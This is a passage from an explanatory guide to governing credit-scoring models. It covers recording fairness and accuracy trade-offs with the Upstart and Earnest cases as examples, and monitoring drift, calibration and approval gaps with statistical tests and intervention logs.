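| Who bears the cost | Model 1: 405 people in group B and 195 in group A go without loans that Model 2 would give them. Model 2: 405 in group A and 195 in group B lose theirs, more borrowers may default, and shareholders probably earn less |
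| Not measured | Differences by age, or by age and gender together |
| Reason | Model 2's expected loss exceeds the tolerance |
| Accountable | Head of retail credit |
| Dissent | Compliance officer: "We are keeping a ratio of 0.70 because of a forecast nobody has tested." |
| Reopen if | Arrears in the trial are below forecast after six months; Model 1's ratio is under 0.67 two months running; or a model within the tolerance turns up |

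The compliance officer has a point. Model 2 fails because its expected loss of 11% exceeds the tolerance, but the interval around that figure includes a small gain. The decision also depends heavily on the tolerance, since the lender would have adopted Model 2 if it had set the limit at 12%. The choice of tolerance therefore needs its own justification, and the specimen gives none.

### Where the demand comes from

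The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019 by an expert group appointed by the European Commission, ask organisations to acknowledge conflicts between requirements such as accuracy and fairness, weigh the risks to fundamental rights, and document the reasons for the balance they choose. The person who decides is accountable and has to keep reviewing the decision. If no ethically acceptable balance exists, the system should not go ahead in that form. The guidelines are still voluntary, but the AI Act refers to them in its preamble, and Annex IV of the Act makes part of what they ask binding for providers.

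The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, published an early version of its advice in the same year. The current version, *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?*, is the most practical of the three sources. The ICO tells organisations to look for trade-offs when they design or buy an AI system, consider technical ways of reducing them, and set up an independent approval process. They should document this "to an auditable standard", including why they adopted or rejected particular technical approaches and how they ranked competing aims. A lender that buys a model has to assess the vendor's trade-offs itself and should state its requirements before the purchase. The ICO also expects organisations to halt a system if they can't find a balance that complies with the law.

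This advice may soon change. Regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026 require the regulator to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026). An ICO (2026) consultation on separate guidance about automated decisions closed later that month. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on both AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

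Singapore's work is the closest to lending. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor, started the Veritas project with banks and technology firms in 2019. In January 2021 it published a method for assessing fairness and applied it to credit scoring. Under this method, a lender estimates how well its system meets its fairness objectives and how uncertain those estimates are. The lender then shows which trade-offs with its other objectives are achievable and explains why the one it chose is preferable to the others. An open-source toolkit followed. Veritas is voluntary too, although in November 2025 the authority proposed broader guidelines on how financial institutions should manage AI risk.

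All three call for reasons, but none specifies how much accuracy a lender should be willing to lose. In the best-documented American case, the parties spent more than three years on a model and never agreed on an acceptable loss.

### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart runs a US lending platform, launched in 2014, where banks and investors fund the loans. Its model predicts whether borrowers will default or repay early, partly from data about their education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that such data could make loans more expensive for people who had attended historically Black colleges, which Upstart disputed. That December, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (a civil rights organisation) agreed that the law firm Relman Colfax would test the model as an independent monitor. The US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB,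 had also required Upstart to research less discriminatory alternatives.

Under the agreement published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), the monitor was to look for alternatives that "maintain" the model's predictiveness. The agreement did not specify whether a very slightly less predictive model would qualify.

The search began because Black applicants' adverse impact ratio was below 0.90, the monitor's threshold for a meaningful difference. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), the third of four reports, describes how the team trained many versions of the model with different combinations of Upstart's variables and different training settings. For each version, the team measured the differences between groups and the prediction error, on a scale that Upstart keeps secret. It ruled out most versions because the error rose too much or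 the ratio didn't improve. An acceptable alternative also had to pass ordinary validation and could not create or significantly worsen a meaningful gap for another group.

The monitor then had to decide how much extra error to accept in an alternative model. Upstart had tested its own model on five separate portions of its data, and from the variation in error between them, the monitor calculated that the average had a standard error of 10 points. If Upstart repeated the exercise on new data, the average would land within 10 points of the first result about 68% of the time, and within 20 points about 95% of the time. The monitor argued that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it deployed the model, so it could hardly reject an alternative whose error fell within the same range. The monitor chose the 10-point range because the objections to it were weaker.

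Two alternatives stood out.

| Compared with Upstart's existing model | Milder alternative | Stronger alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Black applicants' adverse impact ratio | Improves | Improves to at least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |
| Their annual rate of return | 0.45 percentage points less | 1.27 percentage points less |

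Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, so either alternative would have raised its direct income while its partners bore the losses. Upstart answered that it relies on those partners' capital and that they care a great deal about accuracy. The profit estimates also favoured the existing model because they assumed its predictions were exactly right, although Relman Colfax knew that all three models predicted too many defaults.

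Two further tests suggested that the milder alternative would sacrifice little accuracy. It was as good as the existing model at identifying borrowers who would default, so its extra error seems to have come from predicting early repayment. The monitor also trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans from before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the simplified model's on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of five portions of the later data. The results on later loans are weaker evidence than they appear, because the monitor had used data up to 2021, which includes the test period, to decide which variables to remove.

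Upstart objected to how the monitor compared the models. The company preferred to test both on the same portions of data and look at the difference on each portion. For example, the existing model's errors on five portions might be 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and the alternative's 485, 495, 505, 515 and 525. The existing model averages 500, with a standard error of 7, so the alternative's average of 505 is within the monitor's range, even though the alternative is worse by 5 on every portion.

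On the statistics, Upstart seems to be right. Some portions of data are harder to predict than others, but that affects both models alike and says nothing about whether one is better. As with other confidence-interval rules, more testing also narrows the monitor's range. With Upstart's usual 15 tests instead of five, it would be about 5 points, and the milder alternative would only just pass. (The monitor thought that figure too narrow, because the 15 tests overlap.)

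The monitor's better argument was that even a real difference can be too small to matter. Relman Colfax reports that some lenders keep a model in use as long as its performance on later data is no more than 5% worse than in development, and allow less discriminatory alternatives the same 5% margin. A lender that accepts such a decline in ordinary monitoring can't easily call it unacceptable in an alternative that would help Black applicants. The same reasoning can also favour the lender. Upstart typically updates its model only if the average error falls by at least one point, so it had some grounds for treating 4.8 points as a meaningful loss.

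The law didn't settle the matter either. Under the official commentary to Regulation B, a practice may be unlawful if the lender's need can "reasonably be achieved as well" by less discriminatory means. Some courts have asked for an "equally effective" alternative, and others have rejected that wording. The monitor thought a court might well accept its approach, but conceded that a court could also side with Upstart or demand an even larger sacrifice.

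Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor never formally recommended the milder alternative. The monitor instead asked Upstart to apply the method to later models. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) explains that the parties negotiated for another year and a half and then gave up. Upstart had adopted the 0.90 threshold, better searches and nearly all the other recommendations, but not the tolerance. It offered a separate programme with lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, which the other parties declined to join. Upstart also said its stricter approach could reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

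Developers usually tune the existing model to do as well as possible on one measure, so alternatives tend to do slightly worse on it. Relman Colfax warns that if a lender requires an alternative to match the existing model exactly on that measure, it will rarely if ever adopt one, and "even an elaborate model testing protocol risks simply becoming window-dressing".

By 2022, both sides could see which tolerances would allow the milder alternative. If they had argued about the tolerance in 2020, neither would have known which models it would favour. They might not have reached an agreement, or Upstart might have insisted on a tolerance of zero, but everyone would have known that before paying for the search.

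An individual lender has no opponent to negotiate with when it sets its tolerance, so it can more easily pick a convenient number after alternative models have been trained. It should write down the tolerance and its reasons before anyone trains them, preferably stating the tolerance in money or in terms of declines it already accepts elsewhere. The report should disclose any later exceptions.

### Earnest and the cost of missing records

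Massachusetts's July 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest partly concerned records that didn't exist. In *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, the law firm Frost Brown Todd places the settlement among state actions that followed a retreat by federal enforcers. Earnest denied the allegations and settled without admitting any of them, so no court has tested them.

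One of Earnest's models scored applicants partly on the average default rate of former students at their college, which Massachusetts said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often. According to the state Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, people had chosen the model's variables and weights without firm procedures for deciding whether they predicted default. Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. Its policy required the compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion met the company's fair lending rules, but the officer never received any.

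The settlement requires Earnest to hold its internal units accountable for "documenting all decision making when developing new Models". Earnest must also keep an inventory of its models, including the data and algorithms used to train them, their parameters, dates of use and fair lending test results. It must test the models every year, and again after trigger events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep records of individual credit decisions for four years, nearly twice as long as the 25 months Regulation B requires. Earnest must also appoint an internal oversight team with a chairperson, and let employees report concerns about bias without repercussions.

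These terms don't expressly require Earnest to search for less discriminatory alternatives or to report how much accuracy it would lose by adopting one. Earnest could document every step in building a model without comparing it with another.

### Objections to writing trade-offs down

Lawyers may worry most about lawsuits. A US disparate impact case has three steps: the model disadvantages a protected group, the lender shows a legitimate business need, and the applicant shows that a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need. The third step is hard for an outsider who can't train models on the lender's data. The specimen above would give them much of the evidence they need, since it names such a model, states its cost and quotes a compliance officer who objected to the decision.

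Not recording trade-offs has risks too. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office cited internal chat messages in which Earnest's staff discussed individual underwriters' biases and worried that colleagues were misapplying adjustments. It also treated the lack of testing as a violation in itself. A lender that writes no trade-off report still leaves evidence, and much of it will be less carefully written than a report and harder to explain.

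A lender can have its lawyers direct the search and claim that the results are privileged, but then it may be unable to show them to the people who oversee the model. Regulation B has a separate privilege for voluntary self-tests, but it covers only tests that create information the lender couldn't get from its loan files. It probably doesn't protect a search that uses past applications.

The objection therefore stands, at least in the US. It seems fair that a report can help a lender that had good reasons for its choice and hurt one that rejected an alternative with little downside. But a lender can avoid that harm by never searching for alternatives. Voluntary reports will be least common where they would reveal the most, unless regulators also penalise lenders for not searching.

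A second complaint is that the numbers look more certain than they are. For *Risk, Data, Alignment*, Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026) spent nine months with people who build and use credit scores in Nairobi, and found that these people negotiated a model's performance by "technical and political means". In Upstart's case, too, the acceptable loss could be zero, 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on whose method one accepted.

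A report can also give precise figures for the wrong measure. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, argue that US practice concentrates on equal approval rates and interest rates and neglects whether a model is equally accurate for each group. The Upstart monitor did make equal accuracy one of its conditions for an acceptable alternative. But according to a footnote in the Relman Colfax report, it never checked the milder alternative against that condition because Upstart had already replaced the model.

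These are good reasons to publish intervals and list what the lender didn't measure, but they don't justify writing nothing. The lender has to choose a model anyway, and without figures it would be making the same guesses less visibly. The ICO also accepts that values such as fairness are often hard to quantify, but still expects organisations to justify their choices and document their assumptions about how much each aim matters.

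The last objection is that committees approve whatever the developers propose. If the developers bring one good model and two poor ones, the committee's choice is a formality, even if the minutes record it in detail. Written approval rules can also go unfollowed. Earnest's policies required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions to the model, but the state alleged that underwriters made them at their own discretion until 2018.

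Lenders can make this less likely by having someone other than the developers set the tolerance. The validator can also choose which alternatives go to the committee, or can repeat part of the search. Comparing the chosen model with the theoretical frontier of Wilms and Heitz could give the validator a rough idea of how much the search might have missed, though some of that frontier may be unlawful.

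This objection seems the hardest of the three to answer. The Upstart monitor was independent and expert, had unusual access to data, and published its disagreement in detail. Upstart still made the final decision, because the agreement gave the monitor no power to overrule the company.

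## Monitoring for deviations

When the risk committee kept Model 1, it promised to reopen the decision if the adverse impact ratio fell below 0.67 for two months running. It can keep that promise only if someone calculates the ratio every month. The lender also has to write down what it expects before launch so that it can notice deviations. The table lists the invented lender's expectations in the order it can first check them.

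| Quantity | First reading | Expectation at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Data faults | Same day | 12% of bureau files contain a missed payment |
| Inputs | One or two weeks | Same mix of answers as in the development data |
| Scores | One month | 20% of applicants in each of five bands |
| Approvals by group | One month | Adverse impact ratio of 0.70 |
| Early arrears | Six months | 54 of 6,000 borrowers more than 30 days late |
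| Calibration | Twelve months | 180 defaults: 84 in the middle band, 60 in the next and 36 in the top one |
| Ranking power | Twelve months | AUC of 0.76 among approved borrowers |

In the first few months, the lender can check only data on who applies and whom it approves. It cannot check repayment, which the model is supposed to predict, until later.

### Faulty data and changing applicants

Suppose the credit bureau changes its file format one night, and the lender's code reads the now-empty field for missed payments as zero. An applicant with one missed payment then gets 20 points too many, so someone who should score 605 passes at 625. Each score looks plausible on its own, but the share of files with a missed payment has dropped from 12% to zero, and a daily count would reveal this the next morning. The mix of applicants rarely changes that fast, so a sudden change is a good reason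 to suspect the data first.

Slower changes are harder to interpret. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. A new lender enters the market and checks everyone's file for a marketing campaign. Every potential customer now has one more enquiry, and some look riskier although nobody's finances have changed. A stability measure can't distinguish this from a real influx of riskier applicants, so someone has to investigate the cause.

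Lenders also need to check each input separately, because shifts in two inputs can offset each other. If applicants' incomes rise while their time in the current job gets shorter, the average default probability may stay the same. Du Pisanie and colleagues recommend checking the raw values as well as the groups into which a scorecard sorts them. Incomes may drift towards the edge of a group for months before anyone's points change.

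### The population stability index

Most lenders summarise changes in the score distribution with the population stability index (PSI). The PSI uses the same formula as the information value, which is the sum of (a − b) × ln(a/b) over all score bands, where a is the band's current share and b is its reference share. In the example, the invented lender's applicants have become somewhat riskier since launch.

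| Band | At launch | Now | a − b | ln(a/b) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest (declined) | 20% | 26% | 0.06 | 0.262 | 0.0157 |
| Second (declined) | 20% | 22% | 0.02 | 0.095 | 0.0019 |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 20% | 17% | −0.03 | −0.163 | 0.0049 |
| Top | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.0144 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.037** |

The lender now declines 48% of applicants, up from 40%, which means 800 more people declined a month and 13% fewer loans. Most dashboards would not flag this shift because its PSI is below 0.1, which by convention needs no action.

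The number of declined applicants could rise much further without an alert. If each of the two lowest bands grew to 27.5% and the other three shrank to 15%, the lender would decline 5,500 people a month instead of 4,000, but the PSI would be only 0.09. The PSI can also trigger an investigation when the number of declines has not changed. If the lowest band grew to 30% and the second shrank to 10%, the PSI would be 0.11, high enough to trigger an investigation, although the lender would still decline exactly 40%. Because the formula does not account for where the cut-off is, an alert has to be tied to a decision. This lender would do better to monitor the declined share and investigate if it moves by more than two percentage points, or 200 people. With 10,000 applicants, that is about four standard errors, so chance alone would almost never cause it.

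*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces both the PSI and its customary limits to a 1994 book by Lewis. In an example in that book, a PSI below 0.10 means no action, 0.10 to 0.25 calls for some investigation, and anything higher may mean rebuilding the model. Lewis did not derive these limits from a statistical test, and they stay the same regardless of the number of applicants or bands.

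That omission matters most for small portfolios. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million data sets for each of several sample sizes. With 50 borrowers in ten bands and no change in the population, the PSI still reached 0.25 in 24% of cases, which under Lewis' rule could mean rebuilding a good model. With 500 borrowers and a real shift (a true index of 0.1), it reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of cases. They also count the second result against the index, which seems a little harsh, because a true value of 0.1 is at Lewis' threshold for investigating and well below his threshold for rebuilding.

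If nothing has changed, the number of applicants multiplied by the PSI roughly follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bands. For 10,000 applicants in five bands, chance alone would push the PSI above 0.001 in only 5% of months. The invented lender's PSI of 0.037 is almost 40 times that, so the shift is certainly real. A PSI of 0.002 would also nearly always reflect a real shift, but one that hardly anyone would need to know about. Du Pisanie and colleagues conclude that rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically, and that significance tests are of doubtful use in samples as large as those lenders have.

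Potgieter and colleagues propose a replacement that sums (a − b)²/b across the bands. It also gives 0.037 for the shift in the table. Its limits depend on the sample size, the number of bands and the lender's tolerance, which should reduce false alarms in small portfolios. But they recommend a tolerance that shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 applicants, a tolerance of one standard error would be 0.4 percentage points per band. A lender that quadrupled its business would have to halve its tolerance, though a shift of 0.4 points would matter no more to its customers than before. It would make more sense to set the tolerance by how much a shift affects decisions, and use the sample size only to judge whether a measured change is noise.

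### Approval gaps that move on their own

The gap in approval rates between groups can change even without changes to the model. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves which measures stay the same when a group's default rate changes but the characteristics of those who would repay, and of those who would default, do not. The approval rate within each of these two categories stays the same, but the group's overall approval rate changes because it averages the two, weighted by their shares of the group.

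Model 1, for instance, approves 50% of the people in group B who would repay and 14% of those who would default. At launch, 12% of the group would default, so the overall approval rate is 46%. If an economic downturn raises that share to 20%, the approval rate drops to 43% and the adverse impact ratio falls from 0.70 to 0.65. The committee would have to reopen its decision, even though Model 1 still approves half of the group B applicants who would repay.

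The ratio is still useful because it shows that more people in group B are being turned away, which deserves attention whatever the cause. The steadier measure can't replace it because it depends on knowing who repaid, and that information comes too late. Hard times also usually change applicants' characteristics as well as how many default, so the theorem's condition will seldom hold exactly.

John (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, tracked gaps between racial groups in lending data for 2015 to 2024 that included a simulated recession. John retrained a model every year and tested it on the next year's data. The gap in the rate of positive predictions ranged from about 1 to 3 percentage points, and the gap in the true positive rate ranged from 1 to 8 points. Both changed most in the recession years, when unemployment in the data rose from about 5% to over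 15%. The AUC stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 throughout, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed these changes.

The sizes of these gaps mean little for a real lender, because the predictions apparently used a 50% chance of default as the cut-off, which caught very few defaulters. John also reports that adjusting the thresholds for each group narrowed the first gap by 2.6 points without lowering the AUC. This is expected, because the AUC measures ranking and doesn't depend on the threshold.

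### Explanations that shift with the population

The reasons a lender gives for refusing credit can change while the model and the applicant stay the same. SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features, compares each applicant with a reference population. In a scorecard that adds up points, a feature's contribution is the applicant's points for that feature minus the population's average. If recent applicants change jobs more often and owe less than applicants did at launch, the average points for those features will differ. The applicant who scored 605 would then have different contributions when compared with recent applicants, even with the same points.

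| Feature | Applicant's points | Average at launch | Contribution at launch | Average now | Contribution now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 15 | 30 | −15 | 30 | −15 |
| Time in current job | 18 | 26 | −8 | 20 | −2 |
| Loan repayments | 25 | 30 | −5 | 32 | −7 |

At launch, the short time in the job would have been the second reason for refusal. With the newer reference population, it is third and barely counts, although the score is still 605. The invented lender avoids this problem because its method for choosing reasons compares each answer with the best possible answer, which doesn't change unless the scorecard does.

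In John's experiment, at least nine of the ten most important features stayed the same from one year to the next, but their order changed. The rank correlation between consecutive years was 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. During the recession, income and employment became more important and credit score became less important. John retrained the model each year, so the experiment can't separate changes in the explanations from changes in the model.

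John got the steadiest rankings by updating SHAP's reference population with recent applicants. That seems sensible for monitoring, but two people with identical files could then get letters giving different reasons in March and September. A lender that uses SHAP should therefore give the reference population a version number, like the model's. It can also detect drift in the explanations by rerunning SHAP every month on the same few hundred stored applications and checking whether the reasons change while the scores stay the same.

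### The twelve-month wait

A lender with a twelve-month definition of default can't fully check January's forecasts until the following January. By then, the hypothetical lender has made another 72,000 loans. du Pisanie and colleagues describe using stability measures in the meantime. These can show whether the mix of applicants has changed, but not whether the same kind of applicant has become riskier. For example, the FDIC notes that in a recession people may pay their secured debts first and their credit cards last. The score distribution could remain stable while this happens.

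Early arrears provide the first evidence about repayment. The lender expects 54 of each month's 6,000 borrowers to be more than 30 days late after six months. If 72 are late, an excess this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Some late payers catch up, so arrears can warn of defaults but don't show how many borrowers will default.

The FDIC also recommends benchmarking, which means comparing the model's predictions with those from another source before the outcomes are known. The lender could buy a credit bureau's general-purpose score for the same applicants. If the bureau's scores have fallen since launch while the lender's have stayed level, one of the two models fails to account for something. The FDIC warns that the difference doesn't prove the lender's model wrong, because the two scores may use different data or methods.

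The lender can check calibration by comparing forecast and observed defaults once the year is over. The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) set out the Jeffreys test for the models that large banks use to calculate their capital requirements. Banks run the test once for each rating grade and once for the whole portfolio. After D defaults among N borrowers, a beta distribution with parameters D + ½ and N − D + ½ describes which true default rates are plausible. The p-value is the probability this distribution assigns to rates at or below the forecast. A small p-value means the forecast was probably too low.

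Suppose the lender forecast 84 defaults among 2,000 borrowers in its middle band (4.2%) and observed 104 (5.2%). The beta distribution has parameters 104.5 and 1,896.5, and about 1.5% of it lies at or below 4.2%. This p-value gives the lender good reason to think it underestimated the risk. With only 200 borrowers and 10 defaults, nearly the same rate, the p-value would be 27% and the test would be inconclusive.

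The test assumes that borrowers default independently. In a recession many default for the same reason, so a small p-value may reflect one bad year rather than a flawed model. The test is also one-sided. The ECB wants to know whether banks hold too little capital, so the test detects only default forecasts that were too low. A model that exaggerates risk would pass easily, even if it wrongly turned people away or overcharged them. A lender that cares about those people should also test for forecasts that were too high.

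*Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) points out that there is more than one way to correct forecasts. If the average default rate rises from 3% to 4%, the lender could multiply every forecast by 4/3 or add one percentage point to each, and both would match the new average. But a borrower with a forecast of 1% would move to 1.3% under the first method and 2% under the second, which could noticeably change the price of the loan.

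**Ranking power.** The ECB's instructions also include a test of whether the model has become worse at ranking borrowers. It subtracts the current AUC from the one in the original validation and divides the difference by the standard error of the current one. If the AUC has fallen from 0.78 to 0.76 and the standard error is 0.006, the result is 3.3, far more than chance would explain. The invented lender would need a whole year's loans for an estimate that precise. With one month's 180 defaults, the standard error is about 0.02, and chance could easily explain the same drop. The lender also has to calculate both figures for approved borrowers only, because declining the riskiest applicants removes the easiest cases to rank, which lowers the AUC even if the model hasn't changed.

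### Applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

These tests leave out the 4,000 people the lender declines each month. The model forecasts that 8% of the 2,000 declined applicants in the second-lowest band would default. If the true rate were 4%, the lender would be giving up about €80,000 a month in profit and refusing credit to many people who would repay.

Developers usually address this with reject inference, assigning assumed outcomes to declined applicants and adding them to the training data. The FDIC describes development samples of at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. In a simple version, the developer extrapolates the relationship between score and default to applicants below the cut-off. For the second band, this would add 160 assumed defaulters and 1,840 assumed payers for each month of applications, so the new model would be trained on the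 old model's predictions as if they were real outcomes. More elaborate versions adjust the assumed default rate, but the data contain nothing to check the adjustment against.

The lender can also buy bureau data on how declined applicants repaid loans from other lenders. These data record actual repayment, but those loans may have had different terms, and the data exclude people whom every lender refused. The lender can also use loans that reviewers approved for applicants who missed the cut-off, although reviewers presumably picked the applicants who looked better than their scores.

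Approving a few declined applicants at random avoids these problems. If the lender approves 100 of the 2,000 people in the second band each month for a year, each of the 1,200 borrowers represents 20 applicants, and the lender can weight them accordingly when it retrains the model. If the 8% forecast is right, the model was right to decline these people, and the trial costs €204,000 and measures the default rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. If the true rate is 4%, the trial makes a profit of €48,000.

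The FDIC also warns that making loans just to improve a model is "potentially detrimental". This is a serious concern because, if the forecast is right, 96 people would default on loans they would otherwise not have received. A lender can limit the damage by testing only applicants just below the cut-off. At a default probability of 5.5%, each loan loses about €39 on average, compared with €170 for the second band as a whole. In the lowest band, where the forecast default rate is 29%, each loan would lose almost €1,300, so hardly any lender would test there, and errors about those applicants are likely to persist. Smaller loans would also reduce losses, but people may repay a small loan and default on a larger one.

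### What happened to a model left unchanged

Lenders have little reason to publish their own models' failures. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) is the closest thing to a dated, public case. It monitored models on real US mortgages from Freddie Mac, a company that buys home loans from lenders. The models predict prepayment rather than default, and prepayment mostly happens when interest rates fall and people refinance. But the monitoring problem is the same, because changing economic conditions can alter how many borrowers prepay or default, how well the model ranks them, or both.

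Xu separates the two with a standard formula: actual log-odds = α + β × forecast log-odds. For a model that is exactly right, α is 0 and β is 1. If α rises, events have become more common at every score, and the lender can correct the forecasts by shifting them all. If β falls below 1, outcomes at high and low scores differ less than forecast, and someone has to review the model. Xu estimates β only from which loans prepaid in a month, given how many did, so a refinancing wave that raises the number can't be mistaken for a change in β. When Xu instead held α fixed, most of the apparent movement in β came from changes in the overall level of prepayments.

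The study used 1.3 million loans, with 20,000 in each month's monitoring sample. From January 2016 to August 2025, it compared a model that Xu retrained every January with one frozen in 2015. The number of prepayments drifted outside the tolerance for both models, with the first alert in January 2018. A fall in β triggered another alert for the frozen model in April 2018. Over the whole period, its β was about 0.76, so if it gave one loan twice the odds of another, the real odds differed by a factor of about 1.7.

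Retraining helped raise β in 2019 but did not keep the level right. The level alert was active in 69 of 116 months for the retrained model and in 70 for the frozen one, so a yearly update can't replace monitoring. In an earlier test period, one alert coincided with the retrained model's first January update, which is a good reason to record model changes in the chronology log.

Xu also tested how much monthly changes in AUC reflect model quality. Holding β constant and drawing at random which loans prepaid reproduced 78% of the variance in the retrained model's monthly AUC in the earlier period and 70% in the later one. The intervals are wide (57% to 100% and 48% to 100%), but most of the movement a committee would see on its monthly chart probably had nothing to do with the model's quality.

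### How to set alert limits

Every additional measure brings more false alarms. If the lender checks 40 measures a month, it makes 480 checks a year. If an unchanged model would cross the limits 5% of the time, the lender should expect 24 false alarms a year, and staff will soon stop reading them. At 1%, it should expect about five. Limits set three standard deviations from the expected value, the traditional choice for factory control charts, reduce the number to one or two.

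Wider limits make real problems harder to notice. The lender expects 54 borrowers in early arrears per month, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the upper limit on a control chart would be 76. If the true average rose to 62, the count would exceed 76 only about once every 28 months.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small, lasting changes sooner. Each month, the lender subtracts 58 (54 plus an allowance of 4) from the number of borrowers in arrears and adds the result to a running total, which resets to zero if it becomes negative. A total above 30 triggers an alert. With 62 borrowers in arrears every month, the total grows by 4 a month and passes the limit in the eighth month. If nothing has changed, a false alarm should occur only once in several decades. Requiring two bad months in a row is a simpler precaution. If the true adverse impact ratio is still 0.70, the measured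 ratio has about a 2.5% chance of falling below 0.67 in any one month, but only about a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two given consecutive months.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) used CUSUM charts to monitor gaps between groups for 21 combinations of model and data set, after a correction meant to bring each gap below 0.1. Nine triggered an alert within two steps of deployment because the correction had never worked well enough. Five met the target at first and triggered an alert seven or eight steps into a simulated shift. The other seven, including those for the US loan platform Lending Club, never triggered an alert. In one of these, a model of student data, the gap rose from 0.01 to about 0.13 but didn't stay above the target long enough for the chart's running total to reach the alert limit. The researchers chose the size of each simulated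 shift, so the results show how the chart behaves, not how fair lending models stay in practice.

Repeating an ordinary 5% test every month as data accumulate creates another problem, because each test is a new chance for a false alarm. Xu's method works like a series of bets against the claim that the model is still good enough. The bettor starts with €1, and each month the stake grows if the new data count against the claim and shrinks if they support it. If the claim is true, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching €20, however long the betting continues. A stake that grew by half each month would pass €20 in the eighth month.

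Xu tested a minimum acceptable β this way, and neither model crossed the limit in the later period. The alert in April 2018 came from a different rule, which tests whether β has changed at all. The frozen model had become measurably worse but was still within the tolerance Xu had set in advance. A lender has to decide whether it wants alerts for any measurable change or only when a model crosses the limit.

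Statistical limits only help to separate real changes from noise, so the lender also needs limits based on harm. Loans in its middle band break even at 95 defaults out of 2,000. At the forecast 84 defaults, the band earns €59,000 from each month's lending, and at 104 it loses €46,000. The lender would want to reconsider its cut-off above 95 defaults, so that is the natural limit for an alert. But even with an unchanged model, defaults would exceed 95 in about one month in ten. If the lender combines three months of loans and sets the limit at 285 defaults, which is the same rate, the chance of a false alarm falls below 2%. It then has to wait two more months, during which it makes another 4,000 loans in a band that may be losing money.

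## Interventions and how they are traced to outcomes

When defaults in the middle band stay above 95, someone at the lender has to choose a response. They might ask reviewers to read those files more carefully, move the cut-off or, in the worst case, switch the model off. Unless they write down the effect they expect at the time, nobody can judge later whether the response worked.

The table lists seven interventions from smallest to largest, as the invented lender might record them. An overlay is an adjustment that people add on top of the model's score.

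| Intervention | Who may decide | Trigger and reason | Scope and expiry | Expected effect | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Reviewer, within a monthly limit | The file shows something the score leaves out | One application; no expiry | This borrower is a better or worse risk than the score suggests | Defaults among similar overrides after 12 months |
| Data correction | Complaints staff, with a document as evidence | An applicant proves an entry wrong | One file, then all files with the same fault; permanent | New score, perhaps a new decision | Replay with the corrected value; count later complaints with the same cause |
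| Cut-off change | Risk committee | Over 95 defaults per 2,000 loans in the middle band | All new applications; review after 12 months | 500 fewer loans and 35 fewer defaults a month | Defaults in a small sample still approved under the old cut-off |
| Overlay | Risk committee, after the validator's review | A large employer announces its closure | Applicants in one district; six months | 10 points off, because default odds there should rise by 41% | Defaults there against forecasts with and without the overlay |
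| Recalibration | Risk committee, after the validator's test | Default odds 25% above forecast at every score | The table that turns scores into probabilities; until the next one | Forecasts match defaults again | Calibration test on later loans |
| Return to an earlier version | Head of retail credit | New feature code miscounts card debt | All applications from that hour; until a repaired version passes validation | The old scores return | Replay of affected applications on both versions |
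| Suspension | Any of three named managers | Scores are wrong and nobody knows why | All automated decisions; until the committee lifts it | Reviewers decide everything, with long delays | Comparison of their decisions with scores calculated afterwards |

Larger interventions mostly need more senior approval, but the lender lets a single manager order a suspension because a faulty model would decide about 330 more applications for each day spent waiting for a committee. Only the committee can lift the suspension. People who benefit from a change shouldn't approve it alone. The FDIC wants only approved staff to be able to alter model code, because an inappropriate alteration can disguise losses or get around risk limits.

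### Recording why a reviewer disagreed

The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* distinguishes three kinds of override. An informational override rests on a fact the scoring process left out, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. A policy override follows a special rule management has made for certain applications, and an intuitional override rests on judgment alone. If reviewers keep citing the same missing fact, the developer can try it as a feature. If they keep applying the same special rule, the lender can move it into the rule set, where the system will apply it to everyone. The lender can check intuitional overrides only by seeing how the loans perform.

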